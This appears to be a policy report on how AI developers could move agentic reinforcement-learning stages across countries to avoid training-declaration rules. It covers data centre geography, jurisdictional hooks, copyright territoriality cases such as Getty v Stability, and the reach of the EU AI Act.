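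A developer can gain a lot from this stage without improving pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

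### What resists moving

Chips are the main constraint. The earlier estimate of 8,000 H100 chips for twelve weeks for the stage in B used the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, which is too fast for reinforcement learning. At 12.5 percent of the chip's maximum speed, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, the same stage needs about 67,000 H100s. Across the full range, it needs from about 42,000 to 167,000. Newer chips would reduce these numbers, but few countries have a cluster of that size to spare. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost rises from $32 million to about $270 million, and a 2 percent price difference is worth $5.4 million. This makes it even less likely that a developer would move the stage just to avoid filing a report.

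Some leading models need less compute than the worked example assumes. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. If developers keep reducing the compute they need, more countries will be able to host an agentic stage.

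Dividing the run also makes chips easier to find, because rollouts can use spare, older or scattered ones. Ruan and colleagues priced 16 chips split between two cloud providers at $26 to $27 an hour, against $32 to $38 for a tightly linked cluster that customers had to rent for at least a day or a week. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India and Singapore could become important to AI safety if developers train in data centres there. They note that India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. But research supercomputers are not necessarily suited to training AI, and the number of machines is little evidence that any of them is large enough.

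Security risks may deter even a developer that has enough chips. The rollout machines in B need a complete working copy of the model, which the data centre's staff, thieves or the government of B might try to take. Prime Intellect could send its weights to strangers because it was going to publish them anyway. It checked that volunteers were using the correct weights, but those checks did not keep the weights secret. Cursor's base model was already public, but Cursor still had to trust Fireworks with its improvements. A company whose main asset is a secret model has more to lose, though it has already accepted much of the risk if it serves that model to customers from data centres in B.

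Agentic training also depends on infrastructure that developers use for their products. Cursor runs its training environments on the same platform as its commercial cloud agents, and each cluster on that platform can manage hundreds of thousands of simulated computers. Some tools, such as code search, depend on a copy of Cursor's production servers. Rebuilding this infrastructure in B would be slow, but the environments can stay where they are and communicate with the rollout machines over the internet. If distance adds 0.15 seconds to each exchange, a rollout with 300 exchanges takes 45 seconds longer. Asynchronous training can tolerate this delay because other rollouts continue in the meantime.

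Small technical differences between sites can cause more trouble than delay does. Cursor found that a faster but less exact rounding method made training break down after roughly a hundred updates. A developer that mixes chips or software across countries has to make sure the rollout machines and the trainer calculate in nearly the same way.

Staff are the smallest of these obstacles, because hardly any of them have to move. Cursor's engineers could change the code while the run continued. They also watched for unwanted behaviour, such as the model writing long chains of reasoning into code comments, and added rewards to correct it. People can do this work from anywhere with a secure connection. The data centre in B needs technicians, but they don't need to know how the developer trains its models.

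### Where a divided run takes place

Suppose a developer produces the rollouts in B and updates the weights in A, while the engineers who direct both work in C. In INTELLECT-2, rollouts took about 4.5 times as much compute as updates. At that ratio, about 4.9 × 10²⁵ of the 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the worked example would take place in B and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in A. A law that applies to training "in" a country could treat any of the three as the place of training.

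The most natural answer is A, because training means adjusting the weights, which happens only there, and rollouts alone don't change the model. But if A adopted this definition, a developer could keep the rollouts in A and move only the trainer to B. More than four-fifths of the computation would then stay in A without counting as training. At the speed Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, the trainer's share would need about 6,000 H100s for twelve weeks, so many more countries could host it than could host the entire stage.

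If the legal test is instead where most of the computation happens, the answer is B. This fits the usual reliance on compute, but it requires B's authorities to distinguish rollouts from ordinary use of a model. The two differ in what happens afterwards, when a grader scores the output and the trainer uses it to update the model, possibly in another country. A cloud company in B might not know that its customer was training a model. If the developer spread the rollouts over five countries, perhaps none of them would host most of the computation.

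The engineers in C choose the tasks, the rewards and the starting checkpoint, so they have most of the information that a declaration would require. Treating C as the place of training would put the duty to declare on the people best able to fulfil it. But engineers can work from several countries too, and a rule based on who directs the run is closer to regulating the company than the place.

A legislature could avoid choosing by covering any run with a substantial part on its territory. A, B and C could then all require a declaration, and the developer would gain little by moving one part. But each country would have to decide how much counts as "substantial". Without a minimum, a European law of this kind would have covered Composer 2 even if Fireworks had produced only a few hours of rollouts in Europe.

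A developer can also divide the stage into separate runs and merge the resulting models, as the K2-Horizon team did. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest using merging to scale up distributed training. A developer could train one copy in B to use tools and another in a fourth country to search the web, then merge them in A. No agentic training would have happened in A, and each run abroad might be too small to declare. To cover this, A's law would have to count merging as training or require the developer to declare every run that contributed to the merged model.

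## Why AI data centres are built abroad and who has authority over them

A developer that wants to run its agentic stage in country B needs tens of thousands of chips there. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, but American companies are planning very large data centres elsewhere, mainly to get electricity sooner. A developer that trains a model in one of them may have to answer to three governments: the host country's, its own and the data centre operator's.

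### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The European Union had less than 5 percent in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. On these figures, countries other than the United States and China have about 3 million between them.

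Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *AI Chip Owners* adds that these companies commonly build abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the capacity they use from cloud companies.

The five largest known AI data centres are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of 1.475 million H100 chips. The list may miss some foreign sites, because Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of world capacity and consists mostly of American data centres. In an earlier version, Epoch AI ranked DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia fifth in the world by electrical power, at 473 megawatts.

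Agentic training can run at sites much smaller than the largest. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 103,000 H100s, only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The stage in the worked example needs 67,000 H100s for twelve weeks. At Colossus 2's rate of nearly 1,200 H100s' worth of computing per megawatt, that stage needs about 57 megawatts, less than an eighth of the power at Nusajaya.

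Few countries could offer even that today. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries, and many of those regions are probably far too small. But the number of suitable countries should grow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of at least one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear power plant, in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe. They total almost 24 gigawatts: 5 each in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Some of these projects may never reach their announced size.

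American companies have been especially active in the Gulf. The Cipher Brief reports that during President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed to build the largest AI campus outside the United States. OpenAI has a project in the country, Stargate UAE. Transformer, an AI news site, describes a $1.5 billion investment deal between Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company building data centres. It also reports that Amazon has committed $5.3 billion to at least three data centres in Saudi Arabia.

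### Why companies build abroad

The most detailed evidence on motives is a financial model in *The Compute Coalition*, where Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They put it at about $10 billion in the United States, and the table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
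| The data centre opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| The state offers no tax incentives | $338 million |
| Servers face a 20 percent tariff, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| A hot climate makes cooling less efficient | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The model depends on debatable assumptions, so the order of the factors is more reliable than the amounts.

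Fast access to power therefore ranks first, followed by permits and local opposition, because they cause many of the delays. The American estimate assumes a welcoming state such as Texas, but The Daily Wire reports that the governor of Texas has paused new data centres and that New York's governor has ordered a one-year moratorium on some very large ones. In the model, an extra year's delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that technology companies may look to Latin America as American voters turn against data centres.

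Electricity prices and taxes rank third. Capital is harder to rank because the model assumes that companies pay for construction from their own cash flow, but Gulf sovereign wealth funds have invested heavily in AI infrastructure. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists this money among the region's attractions, along with cheap energy and permissive rules on where to build.

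The remaining reasons for building abroad matter mainly for serving customers, and less for training. Some host governments want data centres on their own soil, which is national policy in India, and companies like to answer users' requests from nearby. Chip supply gives American companies little reason to build abroad, since chips cost about the same everywhere and exporting advanced ones can require an American licence.

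AI regulation ranks last among the reasons for building abroad. Transformer attributes the move to "burdensome regulations" as well as energy constraints, but Brookings and Phillips-Robins et al. describe the obstacles as permits, grid connections and environmental reviews. None of these sources documents a developer that moved training abroad to avoid a safety or declaration rule.

That absence is weak evidence about the future, because developers have not yet faced a duty to declare agentic training that they could avoid by training elsewhere, and the Carnegie model does not include AI safety rules. Gomes argues that restrictions drive demand toward offshore providers, but the supporting evidence concerns behaviour such as chip smuggling and employees' use of prohibited AI tools. A closer parallel is Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia to get around American export controls.

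A duty to report probably wouldn't decide where a company builds, because delays are costly. But a developer that already has capacity in B, because power was available there, can engage in arbitrage without building anything. It can move another training run there by doing little more than copying a checkpoint.

### The host country and the operator's home country

Suppose the developer from A rents its cluster in B from an American cloud company. B has authority over the cluster because it is on B's territory, and the United States has authority over the cloud company because the company is American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls such a connection a "jurisdictional hook" and estimates how much foreign computing capacity the United States could reach through such hooks.

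The team searched for data centre projects in 193 countries by asking the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about each country and checking the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, it had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with recorded investment of $360 billion. The team counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclose their computing capacity, so the team used investment as a proxy for it.

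| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies thus operate a minority of the projects but many of the most expensive ones. Their true share of investment could be higher, since they account for about 75 percent of the investment whose operator is known. It could also be lower, because public information about Chinese data centres is scarce. The data predate the Gulf agreements of May 2025.

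Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding the American-operated share of the rest gives

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76,

so the American government might have a hook into about 76 percent of world capacity. Epoch AI's newer figures point to a higher share for AI. If American companies operate 56 percent of the AI capacity outside the United States and China, the total is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or 82 percent.

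A legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same point about the whole AI supply chain, where neither a country's companies nor activity on its territory is enough by itself to give its government control. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain but activity on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam's companies have one position, while its territory hosts four.

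For a training declaration, these shares make the premise "A's law does not follow the stage" much weaker if A is the United States. Washington could require American operators to keep records of training in their foreign data centres, even when the customer is not American. An article in Lawfare says that American regulators lack jurisdiction over data centres overseas, which fairly describes their power to inspect buildings but leaves out their power over American companies. Britain or an EU country would have far fewer operators to work through, so it would depend more on the developer's nationality or on access to its own market.

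A developer could avoid American operators by renting from a local company. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. But every AI project that disclosed its chips used American-designed ones, which may give the US government another way to exert authority.

### Whether American companies should build abroad

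Legal authority over a data centre's operator does little to protect the building. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. Brookings cites this attack in its discussion of security. It also warns that spies or insiders could steal model weights or sabotage equipment, that host governments could compel companies to disclose data or change their operations, and that hosts could gain leverage because large data centres are costly to replace. These risks are greatest at sites that develop leading models, which would include those used for agentic training.

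Brookings wants the United States to work out which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than have companies keep everything at home. The Carnegie model also gives investors a reason for caution. It ranks the UAE first without accounting for the war with Iran, and a prolonged conflict would push the country down to sixth.

The case for global partnerships starts with the shortage of sites and power in the United States. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026), published by the law and policy site Just Security on 30 November, recommends such partnerships and urges companies and politicians to rebuild trust in AI at home. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had already called for more work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, provided that safeguards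 prevent either country from overtaking the United States in computing capacity.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a coalition of democracies that would pool land, power and capital and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Even if the members added a common training declaration, a developer could move a training stage to the UAE, which is not a democracy and which Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank first.

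On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres abroad. He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). As of early December, there appears to be no executive order, bill or regulation to carry out the plan. A new tax would normally have to pass Congress, which Democrats will control from January.

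Even if it became law, such a tax might not prevent arbitrage, because OpenAI and Anthropic could rent data centres from foreign companies unless the tax covered renting as well as building. The tax could also leave more of the world's capacity to foreign operators, and the American government would lose some of the authority it has through American operators.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

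No country owns the high seas or outer space, but a data centre at sea would not escape state authority. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is subject to the authority of the state whose flag it flies, so Liberian law would apply to a data centre on a Liberian ship. If the ship flew no flag, any country's warships could board it. Coastal states also have sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from shore and can claim jurisdiction over platforms built for economic purposes up to 200 nautical miles out.

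A company called HavenCo tried to sell computing beyond the reach of the law. In 2000, it began offering servers on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose owners call it an independent state. Britain does not recognise Sealand and extended its territorial waters past the fort in 1987. HavenCo attracted few customers and closed in 2008.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registers it, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise what their private companies do in space. Owners have less choice over where to register a satellite than a ship, because only a state that launched the satellite, arranged its launch or provided the launch site can register it.

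A flag state or registry state might well not require developers to declare training, and it would then offer them the same advantage as a permissive country on land. A developer based in A would still be subject to A's authority over its own companies. For now, computing capacity in orbit is far too small for the 57-megawatt stage in the worked example. The solar arrays of the International Space Station generate less than a quarter of a megawatt, and the satellite that the American start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025 carried a single H100.

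## Rules that depend on where training happens, as seen in copyright law

A law that applies only to training done within a country's territory is the easiest kind for a developer to avoid, because the developer only has to run that stage in another country. Avoiding a law that applies to sales means giving up customers, and avoiding one that applies to a company's nationality means moving the company.

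Legislatures still have reasons to base a law's reach on where training happens. They can enforce such a law without another government's help, and foreign governments have few grounds to object. A developer can also tell which country's law applies, at least if it runs the whole training stage at one site.

Copyright law is the best-documented example of how a place-based rule works for AI. Developers copy text and images when they download, store and process them for training, and copyright restricts copying without the owner's permission. But these rights exist country by country. Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that an activity such as training is mostly governed by the copyright law of the place where it occurs. A British photographer whose pictures a developer copies in the United States therefore has to rely on American law.

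### Getty Images v Stability AI

In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Stability, a UK-based company, trained the original model on billions of images scraped from the internet, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an account by AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers. Getty's main copyright claim was that Stability had copied its photographs in the UK to train the model. It also claimed that some of the model's outputs copied its photographs, and that Stability had in effect imported an infringing article by letting people in the UK download the model.

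According to the law firm DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025), Stability defended against the training claim by arguing that all the training had taken place outside the UK, so UK law did not apply. Its evidence was that the training had run on cloud servers in the United States. Stability asked the High Court to dismiss the claim without a trial. In December 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, said that the evidence so far strongly supported Stability's account, but she let the claim go ahead because she saw inconsistencies and unanswered questions that a trial might resolve.

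At the trial in June 2025, Getty, as the claimant, had to prove that Stability had done the copying in the UK. It had found no evidence of this and dropped the training claim in its closing arguments. It also dropped the claim about outputs, after Stability started blocking the relevant prompts. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* points out that the court then had no need to apply copyright law to the training. No English court has therefore decided whether training on copyright works without a licence is an infringement. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that British copyright law does not cover training that a company carries out abroad.

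Getty still had the import claim. Under British law, importing or selling an infringing copy of a work can be an infringement. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, so the actual place of production doesn't matter. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) describes the claim as a novel attempt to overcome the territorial limits of copyright. If Getty had won, every generative model trained on unlicensed works could have become an infringing copy once somebody downloaded it in the UK.

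The judge rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of model weights could qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work. Stable Diffusion's weights are numbers derived from the training images, and they never contained the images. Getty won only a small part of its separate trade mark claim.

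Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no judgment. A win would give British copyright owners a way to act against models trained abroad, but it would not settle whether the training itself was lawful, because Getty gave up that claim.

### Who had to prove where training happened

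Getty had to prove where Stability had trained the model, which Stability already knew. In a statement published by the news site BusinessCloud, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds to get this far against a single company. It urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules so that creators could protect their rights without such lawsuits.

Evidence that defeats a claim in one country can support one in another. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that Getty planned to use the British court's findings, including those about training in the United States, in its American lawsuit against Stability.

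The case is not clear evidence of arbitrage. Like the developer in the worked example, Stability was based in one country, trained its model in a second and offered it in the first. But American cloud companies had the chips it needed, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it chose their servers to avoid British law, although the legal result was the same as if it had.

### The EU's attempt to cover training abroad

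The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy works for text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not opted out. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which applies to models placed on the European market, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

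The article does not mention training outside the EU, but recital 106 does. (Recitals are the paragraphs before an EU law's articles that explain its purpose.) It extends the duty to every provider that places such a model on the European market, regardless of where the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards. This is an explicit attempt to prevent jurisdictional arbitrage in training.

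In *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, Quintais doubts that recital 106 of the AI Act can extend EU copyright rules to training done outside the EU. The first of his two objections is that recitals are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that they cannot create rights or duties by themselves, and recital 106 goes further than the article it is supposed to explain.

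Quintais's second objection is territorial. Under EU rules on which country's law governs a dispute, whether copying a work is lawful depends on the law of the place where the copying happens. If a developer copies everything in the United States, American law applies. Selling the finished model in Europe involves no further copying of this kind, so the developer has not broken EU copyright law. Quintais thinks it would be odd to penalise a company for failing to comply with copyright rules it has respected.

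Other lawyers read the duty more broadly. Abbamonte, whom Quintais cites, calls it a "market entry requirement", comparable to safety standards for imported products. The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati argues that EU law can apply to copying abroad if the copying was essential to a model that people use in the EU. She also treats the place of training as irrelevant to Article 53(1)(c) in *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* (2026). Quintais replies that both copyright law and the AI Act treat training a model and making it available as separate acts.

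Alexander Peukert, another copyright scholar, proposes an intermediate reading, under which the outcome depends on where the websites were hosted. The table shows how the three readings apply to a developer that trains in the United States and sells the model in the EU.

| Reading | When the developer has to respect European opt-outs |
|---|---|
| Narrow | Only if some of the copying took place in the EU |
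| Intermediate | If it scraped websites on servers in the EU |
| Broad | Always, because it sells the model in the EU |

The first two readings differ less than they seem to. Quintais thinks that scraping a server in the EU is connected clearly enough to EU territory for EU copyright law to apply, so a developer that wants to avoid the opt-outs would have to move its data collection as well as its training.

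A company could also use data that somebody else collected. The duty in Article 53 applies only to providers of models, and Quintais notes that it does not cover organisations such as Common Crawl, which scrapes the web, or LAION, which prepares datasets. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Responsibility for a single model can therefore be split between a European organisation that handled the data and a company that trained on it elsewhere.

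Quintais sees more promise in what he calls voluntary extraterritoriality. The AI Act provides for a code of practice, and companies that sign it can agree to follow European copyright standards wherever they train. They have an incentive to sign because signing helps them show that they comply with the Act. But a developer determined to avoid the standards can decline to sign.

### What the Parliament asked and the Commission left open

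The European Parliament called for a firmer rule, demanding that EU copyright law apply to generative models on the European market wherever they are trained. It did so in a resolution on copyright and generative AI, adopted on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution did not change the law, but it put the question to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* neither accepts nor rejects Parliament's demand about foreign training. It restates the duty in Article 53 and says that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, supervises all providers, including those that have not signed the code. It also promises to review the copyright directive and consider changes. A developer that did all its copying in the United States still cannot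 tell whether the Commission thinks it has to respect European opt-outs.

The follow-up describes one rule that would have helped Getty with a different part of its case. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, including the names of their web crawlers, the collection period and the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. Copyright owners can use this summary to find out whether a developer used their work. The Commission's description includes no requirement that developers disclose where they trained the model.

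The Commission also expected the Court of Justice to interpret the exception for text and data mining in a pending case, C-250/25. The Hungarian news website operator Like Company accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and of reproducing those articles in the chatbot's answers. A court in Budapest referred four questions in April 2025, two of them about training. The Court of Justice heard the case on 10 March 2026 and is still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

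The Court of Justice of the European Union may not answer the two training questions. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, recommended that it declare both inadmissible. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had already called the Hungarian court's account of the facts murky. As in Getty's case, a copyright owner could not prove what had happened during training.

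Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but he calls that part of the opinion hypothetical and warns that some of his views in it are provisional. The Court could follow his advice in full without deciding this question. But he considers the chatbot's answers directly relevant to the case and finds that applying the publisher's right to them is consistent with territoriality.

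Szpunar also thinks that the exception for text and data mining usually permits training on protected works, as long as the developer does not take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the Court often follows such opinions, although they do not bind it. If the Court adopts Szpunar's view, copyright will give developers less reason to move training out of the EU.

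### What OpenAI told the British government

Britain has considered how copyright law could attract AI training. The UK Government's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024) proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, so that developers could train leading models in the country. It also asked what would encourage them to do so, and whether the government should clarify the status of models trained abroad.

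OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) says companies choose where to train "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that complex and expensive requirements give them a reason to train elsewhere. OpenAI asked for a broad copyright exception without opt-outs. It pointed to the broad exceptions in Japan and Singapore, and said that American copyright law, including fair use, had made its planned $500 billion investment in American infrastructure possible.

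OpenAI objected to applying British copyright law to training in other countries, saying this would infringe those countries' sovereignty. It gave the example of a developer that trains a model in Japan on a work that has one owner there and another in the UK. If British law also applied, the developer might have to pay the British owner for rights that do not exist in Japan. If it later used the same work for training in the United States, it might need another licence.

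These two answers leave a government only the option of a lighter rule, which is what OpenAI was asking for. According to them, developers will train elsewhere if the rule is strict, and the government should not apply the rule to them there. The submission is a lobbying document and names no training run that OpenAI moved because of copyright. It also mentions planning rules and energy costs, which appear to matter a great deal, based on the Carnegie model. Still, it is a leading developer's own statement that the burden of compliance affects where it trains.

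OpenAI warned that developers would probably give the British market lower priority if the UK required more sensitive disclosures than other countries. That threat concerns where a company sells, so developers could make it even against a rule that covered training abroad. OpenAI also said that any transparency rule should match international standards such as the AI Act's, which suggests that developers would resist a declaration shared across countries less than a purely British one. It complained that checking for new opt-outs would require a fresh legal review for each training run, which would be a burden because developers adjust models so often. A duty to declare every agentic run could be similarly burdensome unless small updates were exempt.

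### How far the lesson applies to training declarations

A declaration duty that depended on where training happened would have the same gap as British copyright law. But country A in the worked example could avoid Getty's problem of proof by requiring every developer based there to state where it ran each training stage, including those abroad. The developer would then have to disclose any move abroad or lie about it. A regulator could also demand records and impose fines, whereas Getty had to build its case through a lawsuit.

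Getty's import claim failed because of what the model file contained, but a declaration duty need not depend on the file's contents. Customs officers or testers could not learn where a model was trained by examining its weights, so a rule about imported models would have to require records of how the developer made them.

The territorial objection to recital 106 applies less strongly to training declarations. Quintais objects to using the AI Act to extend copyright law, which already assigns each act of copying to a country. No comparable system assigns training declarations to the country where the training runs. Reporting to A would also conflict less with B's law than a copyright claim would, because A would not be forbidding anything that B allows or making the developer pay for it.

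Moving a training stage to another jurisdiction does less to avoid copyright law than it would to avoid a declaration requirement. Almost every country has copyright law, so a developer that leaves one system enters another. Stability, for example, still faces Getty in an American court. If only jurisdiction A required declarations, a developer could escape the duty entirely by moving to jurisdiction B. But the incentive to move would probably be smaller than with copyright, because a report costs far less than licences for billions of images or damages for using them without permission.

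Copyright disputes also begin with a copyright owner who has been harmed and may be able to notice it. Some of Stable Diffusion's images contained distorted versions of Getty's watermark, which made it obvious that Stability had used Getty's pictures. An undeclared agentic training stage leaves no such mark, and it may not harm anyone who would have a reason to investigate.

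## Rules that depend on where the model is sold or used

A developer that moves agentic training from country A to country B still needs customers, and a rule with a market trigger applies wherever those customers are. If country C regulates the models that companies offer there, the developer can avoid C's rules only by giving up its customers. Product safety law has long worked this way. A ban on selling cars with unsafe brakes also covers imported cars.

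But a law can cover a model and still leave the authority knowing little about how the developer trained it. How much C's authority learns about the agentic stage in B depends on what C's law requires developers to report, and when.

### Which models the EU AI Act covers

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies established outside the EU. It is binding, unlike recital 106, which concerns copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

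Recital 22 of the EU AI Act describes how a European company could avoid the Act by hiring a contractor outside the EU to run an AI system there and send back the results. To prevent this, Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. The provision addresses the use of AI systems abroad, not the training of models there. It also covers AI systems, meaning products built on models, and most of the Act's duties for those systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring.

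A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. The European Commission gives downloads, cloud services, chatbots and mobile apps as examples. The Commission also counts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

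A developer does not necessarily avoid the Act by selling through another company. If it supplies its model to a firm outside the EU that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market and the developer as its provider. The developer can prevent this by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. The other firm then becomes the model's provider, although it may know little about how the model was trained.

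### What the EU counts and what it learns

Under recital 111 of the EU AI Act, compute used to enhance a model before deployment counts towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This includes methods "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Reinforcement learning is not on that list, but the European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They must also count the operations used to generate non-public training data, including data they later discard.

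If a developer produced rollouts in B and updated the weights in A, the compute for both would count towards the European total. Training separate copies and merging them would not lower the total, because the compute used for each copy counts too. Providers can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that score rollouts.

A developer also cannot present the agentic stage as a new, smaller model, because the Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. But another company that does the later training independently becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

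In the worked example, the agentic stage used three-quarters as much compute as pretraining. An independent company that ran this stage in B and sold the result in the EU would therefore count as a provider. Cursor would also count as one if it really contributed 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, because that is more than five times the compute used for the original model. Such a company would have to document only its own modification, which here is the stage that a training declaration would describe.

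A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining begins. The developer in the worked example plans to use 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, 14 times the threshold. If it intends to sell the model in the EU, it should notify the Commission around the start of pretraining, long before the agentic stage.

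The notification can be very short, however. It has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate, which is allowed to be off by up to 30 percent. It doesn't have to mention reinforcement learning or the countries where the developer will train. But the Commission strongly advises providers that want to argue their model poses no systemic risk to include training techniques and expected tool use.

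According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. But because this duty applies to models on the market, the developer may have finished the agentic training stage before anyone can ask for the documentation.

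A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation and deals with the AI Office, so the Office has a contact on EU territory. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

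### New York, California and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful models, which they call frontier models. California's SB 53 is already in force, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

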